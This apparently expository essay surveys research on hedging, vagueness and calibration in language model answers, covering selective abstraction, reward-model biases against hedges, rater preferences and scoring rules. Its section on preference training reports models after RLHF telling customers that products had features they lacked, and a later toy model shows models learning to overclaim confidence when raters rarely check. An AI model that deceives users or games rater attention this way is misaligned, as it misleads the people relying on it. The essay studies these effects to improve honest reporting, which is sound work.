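A forecaster answering a fixed question can only be more cautious by moving the number towards 50%, but someone writing prose can also make the claim vaguer. A biographer who isn't sure of a birth year can write "born in 1912", "born around 1910" or "born in the early twentieth century". Each version is more likely to be true than the one before, but less informative. A grader who only marks claims true or false will therefore favour the vaguest writer. Calibration and AUROC don't solve this problem, because they measure confidence in whatever claims the writer chose to make.

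### Accuracy against informativeness

Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They studied it by asking people to rank estimates of different precision by preference.

Suppose a reader knows only that someone was born in the twentieth century, which leaves 100 possible years. A claim that narrows these to *n* years gives the reader log₂(100/*n*) bits of information. The chances in this table are invented.

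| Claim | Years it allows | Chance it is true | Information if true (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1912 | 1 | 50% | 6.6 |
| Born around 1910 (1905–1915) | 11 | 85% | 3.2 |
| Born in the early twentieth century (1901–1930) | 30 | 99% | 1.7 |
| Born in the twentieth century | 100 | 100% | 0 |

The best choice depends on the penalty for a mistake. Suppose a true claim scores its information content in bits and a false one loses a fixed penalty. The exact year has the highest expected score if the penalty is below about 1.8 bits, "around 1910" if it is between 1.8 and 7 bits, and "the early twentieth century" if it is higher. An accuracy score alone would always favour the last row, from which the reader learns nothing new.

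Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how coarse their answers should be. When people knew little, they often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified, apparently because a very coarse answer seemed too uninformative to offer. If "don't know" was available, they could choose it instead of being too precise or too vague. An essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern argues that people's overly narrow estimates may therefore reflect a wish to be informative, not overconfidence. Human raters may also want a model's answers to be informative, in which case they wouldn't necessarily reward vagueness.

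### Measuring both in long answers

Judging answers by the share of their claims that are true is especially misleading when the answers are long. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that this share falls gradually as answers get longer, so a model can raise it just by stopping early.

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure how much information an answer contains as well as how much of it is true. They split the answer into single claims and ask how far each one narrows the possibilities. If *N* people are in a database and *n* of them fit the claim, its information is

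$$I = 1-\frac{\log n}{\log N}$$

The database Wikidata lists about 12.35 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. A false claim that someone was born in London also scores 0.39, because the score doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, so readers need an error rate alongside it.

A method called selective abstraction makes doubtful claims vaguer. The model rates its confidence in each claim. For any claim below a chosen threshold, it writes less and less specific versions and rates those too. It keeps the most specific version that meets the threshold, or drops the claim if none does, and then rewrites the answer. In 2023, for example, Google's Bard chatbot wrongly said that the James Webb telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The less specific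 claim that the telescope had taken pictures of such planets would have been true.

Using five models, Goren and colleagues compared making doubtful claims vaguer with deleting them. They averaged the error rate over different amounts of retained information. For biographies written by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the average error was 11.6% with deletion and 7.5% with vaguer claims. Across the five models, using vaguer claims instead of deletion reduced this error by an average of 21% for biographies and 13% for answers on other subjects.

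A developer can also set a target error rate. For each claim in a set of trial answers, the procedure finds the lowest threshold at which the selected version is correct. For a 10% target, it then picks a threshold high enough that the selected version is correct for about 90% of those claims. Error rates on new answers came close to the targets. The method still depends on the model's stated confidence, so it can't fix a false claim that the model gives high confidence.

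*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 prompts. A separate scorer checked each claim against evidence, and the system then kept the claim, replaced it with one vaguer version or dropped it. One version of the system used thresholds tuned on other prompts to preserve as much supported detail as possible while limiting errors, and another used fixed thresholds. The approximate counts below are calculated from the paper's published totals.

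| Version | Claims kept as written | Made vaguer | Dropped | Unsupported claims left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 11,705 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Tuned thresholds | 10,820 | 260 | 620 | 150 |
| Fixed thresholds | 8,840 | 2,110 | 760 | 70 |

Tuned thresholds raised the share of supported claims from 92.3% to 98.7% and left most of the text unchanged. Fixed thresholds raised it only slightly further, to 99.3%. To remove about 80 more errors, the system dropped about 2,000 more claims or made them vaguer, about 25 per error. This is hedging in the sense used here, because most of those claims didn't need the extra caution. A score that counted only unsupported claims would still rank the fixed thresholds first.

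### Before and after preference training

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison, testing Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. In the main test, the model acts as a shopping assistant that has information about the products, while the customer sees only the prices.

One of their measures is how often answers contain "weasel words", vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, as in "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases." After RLHF, weasel words increased by 26.8% in the shopping test and by about 10% in both a test with a wide range of assistant roles and a test on politics. This supports the idea that preference training makes prose vaguer.

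But the models' claims about the products became bolder. Liang and colleagues created equal numbers of cases in which the product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or came with no information about it. A language model then classified what Llama-3-8B told the customer.

| What the model had been told | Said the product had it, before | Said the product had it, after | Left it uncertain, before | Left it uncertain, after |
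|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

The model left the matter uncertain in 32% of all cases before RLHF and 6% after. Its statements also became much less useful, removing about 7% of a customer's uncertainty about the feature, down from about 30%. These percentages are based on the mutual information between the facts and the statements, the log score's measure of resolution, calculated from the full results. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from its answer probabilities, and concluded that the decline was mostly because the model stopped reporting the facts, rather than because its beliefs became less accurate.

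Vague wording and bold claims can increase together because one answer contains many statements. An assistant might say that a phone has 5G when it doesn't, and add that many experts consider the phone a good choice. A count of qualifiers would show more hedging, even though the customer needed the hedge on the 5G claim.

Both results call for some caution. The training rewarded satisfaction in a setting where an honest answer could disappoint the customer, so it may have had a stronger effect than ordinary preference training. Identifying weasel words is also subjective. Human annotators agreed with one another only slightly, although the language model that did the labelling matched their majority label 70–90% of the time.

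*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) compares base models with their post-trained chat versions on trivia questions. It uses a simulated listener, a language model that accepts or rejects an answer according to how confident the answer sounds. The table gives AUROCs for the listener's confidence.

| Model | AUROC, base | AUROC, chat | Right answers accepted, base | Right answers accepted, chat | No answer given, base | No answer given, chat |
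|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.63 | 76% | 58% | 1% | 14% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.57 | 0.59 | 40% | 98% | 13% | 3% |
| Llama3-70B | 0.53 | 0.61 | 30% | 98% | 13% | 2% |

The Llama chat models sounded far more confident than their base models, while Mistral's chat model became more reticent. After post-training, the wording of all three models was slightly more informative but still a poor guide to which answers were right. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

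Neither study measured how specific the claims were. A researcher could fill that gap by comparing long answers from a model just before and just after preference training on Goren and colleagues' measure, the number of claims, and the share of claims that are true. If training made models needlessly vague, information per claim would fall by more than the gain in accuracy required.

### Blanket disclaimers and useful hedges

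The number of hedges in a model's answers doesn't show whether they help readers. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right and adds "this may be inaccurate" to every one. Like a constant forecast, the disclaimer is accurate but uninformative. Now suppose the model hedges on only 30 answers, 20 of them wrong and 10 right. Of the other 70 answers, 60 (86%) are right, so a reader can trust them more. Placing the 30 hedges at random would lower that figure to about 70%, making them no more informative than the blanket disclaimer.

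*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) examines whether models use hedging phrases consistently. If a model's "perhaps" always meant that it was 90% confident, a reader could learn to read it that way. Liu and Cohan calculated the average confidence behind each phrase for 13 models and 11 datasets, measuring confidence by agreement between sampled answers.

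The phrases expressed similar levels of confidence, and those levels changed with the subject. A phrase's average confidence on one dataset predicted the model's confidence with an average error of 8 to 16 percentage points on new questions from that dataset and 12 to 29 points on questions from other datasets.

Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order on every dataset, but much of that agreement came from counting the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. With that category removed, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. For these models, the presence or absence of a hedge seems to be a more dependable signal than the choice between "likely" and "possibly".

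*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces RALC, a method that chooses the hedge outside the model. RALC starts with a confidence signal, such as the share of 20 sampled answers that agree in meaning. It corrects the signal with Platt scaling, looks up hedging phrases that convey roughly the corrected level of confidence, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. For comparison, Yeh and colleagues simply told models to hedge precisely when uncertain. The table gives average AUROCs for five models, with three language models judging how confident each answer sounded.

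| Test | Plain answers | Told to hedge | RALC, using the original wording | RALC, using agreement between samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.513 | 0.565 | 0.533 | 0.636 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 0.498 | 0.521 | 0.488 | 0.588 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.610 | 0.627 | 0.600 | 0.664 |

Telling models to hedge raised AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.05, and on SQuAD 2.0 the hedges were barely better than chance. Agreement between samples did better on all three tests, though results varied a good deal between models.

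RALC can also express a similar amount of doubt about nearly every answer, much like reporting 80% confidence every time. It probably did this on SQuAD 2.0, where the original wording contained no information about which answers were right. Rewriting the answers based on that wording still cut calibration error by 43%, but AUROC stayed at chance.

### Training a model for its listener

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used preference training to produce useful hedges. They sampled ten responses from Mistral-7B to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A simulated listener saw each response with the answer removed, so it had to judge the response by its wording, tone and detail.

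They then built preference pairs from the results. Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected shared the top rank. Right answers that it rejected ranked next, and wrong answers that it accepted ranked last. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Mistral's AUROC, calculated from the listener's judgments, rose from 0.54 to 0.74, compared with 0.58 after training on correctness alone.

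The benefit also held when people judged the answers. Five annotators judged each Mistral version's answers to 100 questions, and the analysis left out questions whose answers they already knew.

| Version | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral-7B | 31 | 6 | 32 | 10 |
| After LACIE | 30 | 7 | 17 | 24 |

After the training, the annotators accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and almost the same number of right ones, so the share of accepted answers that were right rose from 49% to 64%. The sample is small, but hedging on every answer would have led them to reject more right answers too. In 100 answers that the researchers checked by hand, the trained model hedged more on wrong answers and gave slightly more detail on right ones. It answered "December", with 100% confidence and the explanation "Pearl Harbor. Duh.", when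 asked the month of the Pearl Harbor attack.

Some of the improvement came from giving fewer and less informative answers. The share of trivia questions left unanswered rose from 1% to 25%, although the training data contained no examples of declining to answer. On TruthfulQA, the truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while informativeness fell from 0.99 to 0.90. Truthfulness gained more than informativeness lost, but the preference order was designed to favour caution by ranking acceptance of a wrong answer as worse than rejection of a right one.

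### Can too much doubt help the user?

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) makes a case for an AI that expresses more doubt than its accuracy warrants. In a preregistered experiment, 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They practised with true answers, then with predictions from an image classifier with 94% accuracy, and then took a test without help.

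All participants saw predictions from the same classifier, but in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated its high accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, most of which were below 10% or above 90%. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their reliability term fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' terms hardly changed. According to the fitted averages, when these participants said 90%, the true chance was about 68% before they saw the predictions and 77% afterwards.

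The argument is that a well-calibrated and very accurate AI has to be nearly certain most of the time, which sets a bad example for people who are already too certain. This depends on users starting out overconfident and on the goal being to improve the judgments they later make without the AI. For decisions made with the AI, the paper cites earlier work in which more extreme predictions led to more accurate decisions. The experiment covered one image task, one level of accuracy and a single session, and it expressed confidence in numbers, so it doesn't show that hedged prose would have the same effect.

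Participants also didn't learn which cells were hard to judge. Resolution rose by 0.010 in the cautious group, but this wasn't clearly more than in the other groups. Participants had mostly learned to make all their estimates less extreme, which would harm someone who was already too cautious. The researchers want developers to keep the calibrated probability available and to disclose any version they have adjusted for teaching.

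## What do raters and reward models reward now?

Hedges survive preference training only if they don't lower an answer's reward much. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how phrasing affects reward in a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. They asked for the capitals of countries and tried answers with 30 phrasings that language models often use, such as "I think it's". Plain statements got an average reward of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

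Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap of 5.89 points between plain and hedged statements means raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. Real raters had only a mild bias against hedges and did not favor emphasis. Zhou and colleagues searched four of the datasets behind this reward model and found hedges in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

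A 9% difference corresponds to a reward gap of at most about 0.2, roughly a thirtieth of the gap in the reward model's scores. The gap in those scores is probably larger partly because the test answers were so short that the phrasing made up most of the text. In real comparisons, the two answers differ in many other ways. Models may also hedge more when they know less, so raters may have rejected some hedged texts because they contained worse answers.

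The models' wording changed in the direction we would expect from these rewards. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, base models hedged more often than they used emphatic phrases, and the RLHF versions did the opposite. A supervised version of GPT-3 still hedged more often than it used emphatic phrases. This suggests that preference training caused the change, although the three published GPT-3 models may differ in other ways.

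### Newer reward models

The OpenAssistant reward model is old, but newer ones have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested it alongside four recent models, including the one at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They argue that if a reward model can tell right answers from wrong ones on a task, it should rank four kinds of answer in this order:

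1. a right answer stated plainly
2. a right answer with a hedge
3. a wrong answer with a hedge
4. a wrong answer stated plainly

The Brier score, where lower is better, gives the same order. If a plain statement means 95% confidence and a hedged one means 60%, a plain correct answer scores 0.0025, a hedged correct answer 0.16, a hedged wrong answer 0.36 and a plain wrong answer 0.90.

The hedged answers began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The questions came from four benchmarks covering maths, general knowledge and reasoning. All five reward models preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, which reverses the last two places in the ranking. Hedging the right answer lowered the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer by an average of 22.6%.

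These two failures have different effects on training. If plain wrong answers beat hedged wrong ones, a language model is rewarded for dropping its hedges even when it doesn't know the answer. This preference fits Leng and colleagues' finding that reward models prefer high confidence scores on bad answers. If a plain wrong answer beats a hedged right one, training can also favour the wrong answer over the right one.

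### Removing one direction

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the reward models. A reward model's last layer calculates the reward from a long list of numbers, the model's activations. The researchers averaged the activations for hedged answers and for the same answers without hedges. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in the space of activations that represents hedging. If *h* is the activation for a new answer and *p* is that direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected activation is

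$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

The product *p*·*h* measures how far the activation lies along the hedging direction. When α is 1, the correction removes the activation's component in that direction completely, and the last layer calculates the reward from the rest.

After the correction, the reward models scored unhedged answers higher than hedged ones on questions where they ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and lower on questions where that ranking was wrong. The models therefore already had some information about how reliable their rankings were, but the general penalty for hedging had hidden it. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% both before and after the correction.

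In a second test, the researchers added a "low", "medium" or "high" confidence label to the right answer and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. They then calculated the rank correlation between that label and whether the reward model had picked the right answer over the wrong ones. A correlation of zero means the preferred label carries no information about whether the model picked correctly. They removed one direction for each label, using different values of α.

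| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 |
| OpenAssistant | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for the larger Qwen model but cut it by more than half for the two Llama models. In the Llama models, the same directions must have encoded both a bias towards high confidence and useful information about correctness. At α = 1.5, the correlation was close to zero for every model. A developer would therefore need questions with known answers to choose the right strength for each reward model.

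### Correcting one bias can worsen another

Fixing a reward model can also have side effects that appear only when someone trains a language model with it. For example, reward models have often favoured long answers, so developers sometimes subtract a penalty for each token. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied this fix by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model from the table. They used no length penalty in some runs and penalties of 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens in others, with four random seeds for each setting.

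As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%, while accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedges add words. At the highest penalty, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8 points, on top of any bias against its meaning. The penalty doesn't fully explain the rise in stated confidence, since a high confidence number takes about as many tokens as a low one. Shorter answers may also leave the model fewer tokens to work out whether it is right.

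In the runs without a penalty, stated confidence, AUROC and TriviaQA accuracy all stayed at their starting levels, even though the reward model gives hedged answers lower scores. So training against a biased reward model doesn't always make stated confidence less informative. However, the starting model had already been through post-training, and earlier preference training may already have had most of its effect.

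Standard tests of reward models can't detect this kind of side effect. They score a fixed collection of answers, while a language model in training moves towards new answers that earn more reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed collection, even one that includes the true quality of every answer, can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or goes too far. They reviewed 30 published papers on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out a shift.

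They also retested Fein and colleagues' length-bias correction by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. The correction improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with the hedging correction, so its effect on a model's wording is unknown.

### What raters choose

Raters in different settings prefer different kinds of answers. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for patterns in seven preference datasets. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents the difference between two answers using a few recurring features, and had a language model describe each feature. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred over another of the same length. The table shows features related to confidence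 in four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8% |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1% |

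Raters penalised uncertainty in HH-RLHF but penalised definitive opinions in PRISM, where researchers had encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion. PRISM's raters also disliked answers that declined to give an opinion on such subjects (−14%). Developers often mix datasets, so one reward model may learn from conflicting preferences.

These figures are weak evidence about factual questions, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers. The HH-RLHF feature also combines uncertainty with deflection, so raters may have disliked only the deflection, and not hedged answers such as "it was probably 1586."

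People may also care more about directness when comparing answers than when describing their values in general. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared the reasons that raters gave for their choices in HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, with statements that PRISM participants wrote before they talked to a model. The HelpSteer2 raters heavily emphasized direct, correct answers, while the PRISM participants wrote more often about tone, fairness and safety.

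### Confident wording hides errors

Raters who want correct answers may still reward wrong ones if they miss the errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone makes errors harder to notice. They gave five language models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, or no instruction about tone. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The figures exclude refusals.

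| Instruction to the model | Answers the crowdworkers marked as containing errors | Answers the researchers marked as containing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the most errors in cautious answers and the fewest in assertive ones, while the researchers found the opposite. The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Raters without such instructions may notice even fewer errors.

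Judging from their percentages, the researchers checked only about 50 to 60 answers of each kind. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% for the assertive answers is too large for that. The researchers also knew what they were testing, which could have affected their marks.

A different group rated the answers' overall quality, and those ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers sounded. This doesn't prove that assertiveness raised the ratings, because better answers might also sound more assertive. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues found that refusing a reasonable request lowered overall ratings the most, while factual errors lowered them much less. Training on such ratings would penalize a model more for declining to answer than for making something up.

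### What people want from an adviser

Psychologists have studied this problem with human advisers. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident one. Two of the experiments also examined whether the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed, and it did.

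Psychologists call the tendency to treat confidence as a sign of accuracy the confidence heuristic. *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (Wake Forest University, 2001) reports that students chose the more confident adviser and thought that adviser had been right more often, even when this was false. In forecasting terms, they mistook sharpness for resolution.

But people don't dislike every expression of uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants rated advisers who said they were "not sure" below confident ones, but did not mark advisers down for giving a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one event was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain. However, Chicago Booth's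 *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* notes that people disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably".

People also followed uncertain advice in a larger set of experiments. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice …* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023), 17,615 people made predictions, mostly about sports, for money. They saw advice from a statistical model or a person and could use it in place of their own guess. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points in a football game. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In 11 of the 12 studies, people who saw the range were more likely to follow the advice, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant.

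In the reward model tests, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" comments on the speaker's own confidence, like the "not sure" that people marked down. An interval adds information about the event and keeps the best guess, so a model could use one to express uncertainty in a form that human raters accept. Reward models might still penalize it, given their bias towards high confidence scores.

Raters who compare two answers to one prompt also can't see how a model's confidence varies across prompts. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who hear from the same adviser repeatedly treat variation in the adviser's confidence as a sign of expertise. An adviser can seem more expert by being less confident on average, as long as the confidence varies more. When a prompt warrants hedging, a rater who sees only that prompt can't tell a model that hedges only when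 it should from one that always hedges.

### What happens when errors come to light

The advantage of confidence depends on whether the audience finds out who was right. Gaertig and Simmons, citing work by Tenney and colleagues and by Sah and colleagues, say that people prefer overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when feedback on accuracy is hard to get. Once people can see a confident adviser's errors, confidence can make the adviser less credible.

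Zhou and colleagues gave people this kind of feedback in a trivia game. Players saw an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking it up. In an earlier version without feedback, players treated the absence of a hedge as confidence, relying on about 90% of both plain and emphatic statements but only about 10% of hedged ones.

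When the AI gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, players made the right decision in 76% of those rounds. This rose to only 86% in the next 30, even though the AI's wording then matched its accuracy perfectly. In another version, the AI instead hedged on five right answers. Players did worse at first (66%) but recovered to 98%. The confident errors had a more lasting effect and made players slightly more willing to rely on hedged answers, so the AI's wording was no longer a clear signal to them in either direction. Each version had only 25 players, so the exact figures are uncertain.

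Misplaced hedges also hurt users. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI and decided whether to accept its contributions. When the researchers hedged only the wrong contributions, acceptance of these fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of right ones hardly changed. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 69% were on errors. Acceptance of the right contributions that the AI hedged fell from 87% to 49%. A rater who marks down a hedge on a right answer is therefore responding to a real loss for the user.

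### A small model of partial checking

A simple model can show how a rater's checking and taste for confidence affect what a language model learns to report. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a language model believes that its answer is right with probability *q* and states a confidence of *r*. With probability *v*, the rater checks the answer and gives a reward of −(*r* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the Brier score with its sign reversed. If the rater doesn't check, the reward is *gr*, so more confidence always earns more. The expected reward is

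$$-v\left[(r-q)^2+q(1-q)\right]+(1-v)\,g\,r$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *r* to zero gives the best report:

$$r^*=q+\frac{(1-v)\,g}{2v}$$

The model's reported confidence can't exceed 1. If the rater checks every answer, the extra term is zero and the model does best by reporting its belief. With *g* at 0.2, it does best by adding 0.1 to its belief if the rater checks half the answers and 0.4 if the rater checks a fifth.

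The earlier forecaster example shows how this affects calibration and resolution. The forecaster has four groups of 25 claims, in which 96%, 64%, 36% and 4% of the claims are true.

| Share of answers checked | Reports for the four groups | Reliability | Resolution | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96%, 64%, 36%, 4% | 0 | 0.116 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 100%, 74%, 46%, 14% | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 100%, 100%, 76%, 44% | 0.100 | 0.103 | 0.84 |
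| 5% | 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.50 |

When the rater checks half the answers, the forecaster overclaims but still gives each group a different number, so recalibration can correct the reports. When the rater checks a fifth, the forecaster reports 100% for every belief above 60%. The top two groups then get the same number, and no correction based on the reports alone can separate them. When the rater checks one answer in twenty, the reports lose all their information.

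Hosking and colleagues' results can be used to roughly estimate realistic values for *v*. If crowdworkers flagged only real errors and found every error they checked for, they effectively checked 57% of cautious answers, 21% of ordinary ones and 9% of assertive ones. With the same *g*, the best report would be 8 percentage points above the model's belief at the 57% rate and 37 points above it at the 21% rate. At the 9% rate, the best report would be 100% whatever the model believed. An assertive tone could therefore increase reward both by appealing to raters and by making them less likely to notice mistakes.

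Now suppose that raters punish confident errors more heavily when they find them. If a check shows that the answer is wrong, the rater subtracts an extra *cr*, so the penalty grows with the stated confidence. The best report becomes

$$r^*=q+\frac{(1-v)\,g}{2v}-\frac{c\,(1-q)}{2}$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The last term is largest for doubtful claims, because they are the most likely to be wrong. The table uses a penalty of *c* = 2 and keeps *g* at 0.2.

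| Belief | 50% checked, no penalty | 50% checked, with penalty | 20% checked, no penalty | 20% checked, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 90% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 64% | 74% | 38% | 100% | 68% |
| 36% | 46% | 0% | 76% | 12% |
| 4% | 14% | 0% | 44% | 0% |

When the rater checks half the answers, the penalty makes the model report an 80% belief as 70%, where it would otherwise overclaim. The penalty also makes it report both of its two lowest beliefs as 0%, so reports can lose resolution at the bottom of the scale as well as the top. When the rater checks only a fifth of the answers, the same penalty is too weak to stop the model from reporting an 80% belief as 100%. A language model that can recognise the subject of a question could therefore learn to overclaim about obscure facts and be too cautious about facts that raters usually look up.

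Forecasts are the extreme case: *v* is zero, so the reward depends only on the raters' preferences. If raters always prefer more confidence, a forecast of 100% earns the most reward. If they think 60% sounds most reasonable, a forecast of 60% earns the most reward for every event, regardless of the model's own estimate. Only the penalty for moving away from the starting model would then keep the forecasts informative.

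## Which reward rules make bold and accurate claims pay?

When raters check few answers, a confident tone can earn reward whether or not the answer is right. If the correct answers are known, a program can check everything the model answers, but what the model learns still depends on how developers score right and wrong answers.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability *q* of being right, giving it earns *q* points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that guessing scores higher on average under any grading of this kind, however small *q* is. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Under right-or-wrong grading, even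 a random date scores higher on average than "I don't know", because it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

If the grader looks only at the answer, "3 July, but I'm not sure" earns as much as "3 July". The rule rewards answering, whatever confidence the model states, so the reward does nothing to keep that confidence accurate.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers strictly as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower under its rubric than an answer with invented details. A model that abstains when unsure will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because adding a few tests for made-up facts would have little influence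 by comparison.

### Setting a confidence threshold

They propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the question. The expected score for answering is

$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive only when *q* is greater than the threshold *t*. At a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper lists the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A threshold of zero is ordinary grading, with no penalty for wrong answers.

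Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions because the harm from a mistake depends on how the model is used. If the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores best. If the instructions state the threshold, the model can adjust to it, and testers can vary the threshold to see whether the model's error rate changes.

A threshold also rewards some kinds of information. The earlier forecaster had four groups of 25 claims, of which 96%, 64%, 36% and 4% were true. Here, each claim is an answer that a model can give or withhold, and the threshold is 75%. A model that can distinguish the groups answers only in the top group. It gets 24 right and 1 wrong, for 21 points. A model that can't distinguish the top two groups assigns each of those 50 answers an 80% chance of being right, so it gives them all. It gets 40 right and 10 wrong, for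 10 points.

With a 50% threshold, both models answer the same 50 questions and earn 30 points. A single threshold rewards extra information only when that information changes whether a model answers. Wu and colleagues use the BAS score, which removes this limitation by averaging over all thresholds.

### Why proper scoring rules also reward information

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy, but a forecaster who honestly says 50% every day is honest too. Proper rules also give a better expected score to a forecaster who knows more. To see why, let *S*(*r*, 1) be the reward for reporting *r* when a claim is true and *S*(*r*, 0) the reward when it is false, with higher rewards better. The expected reward at an honest report is

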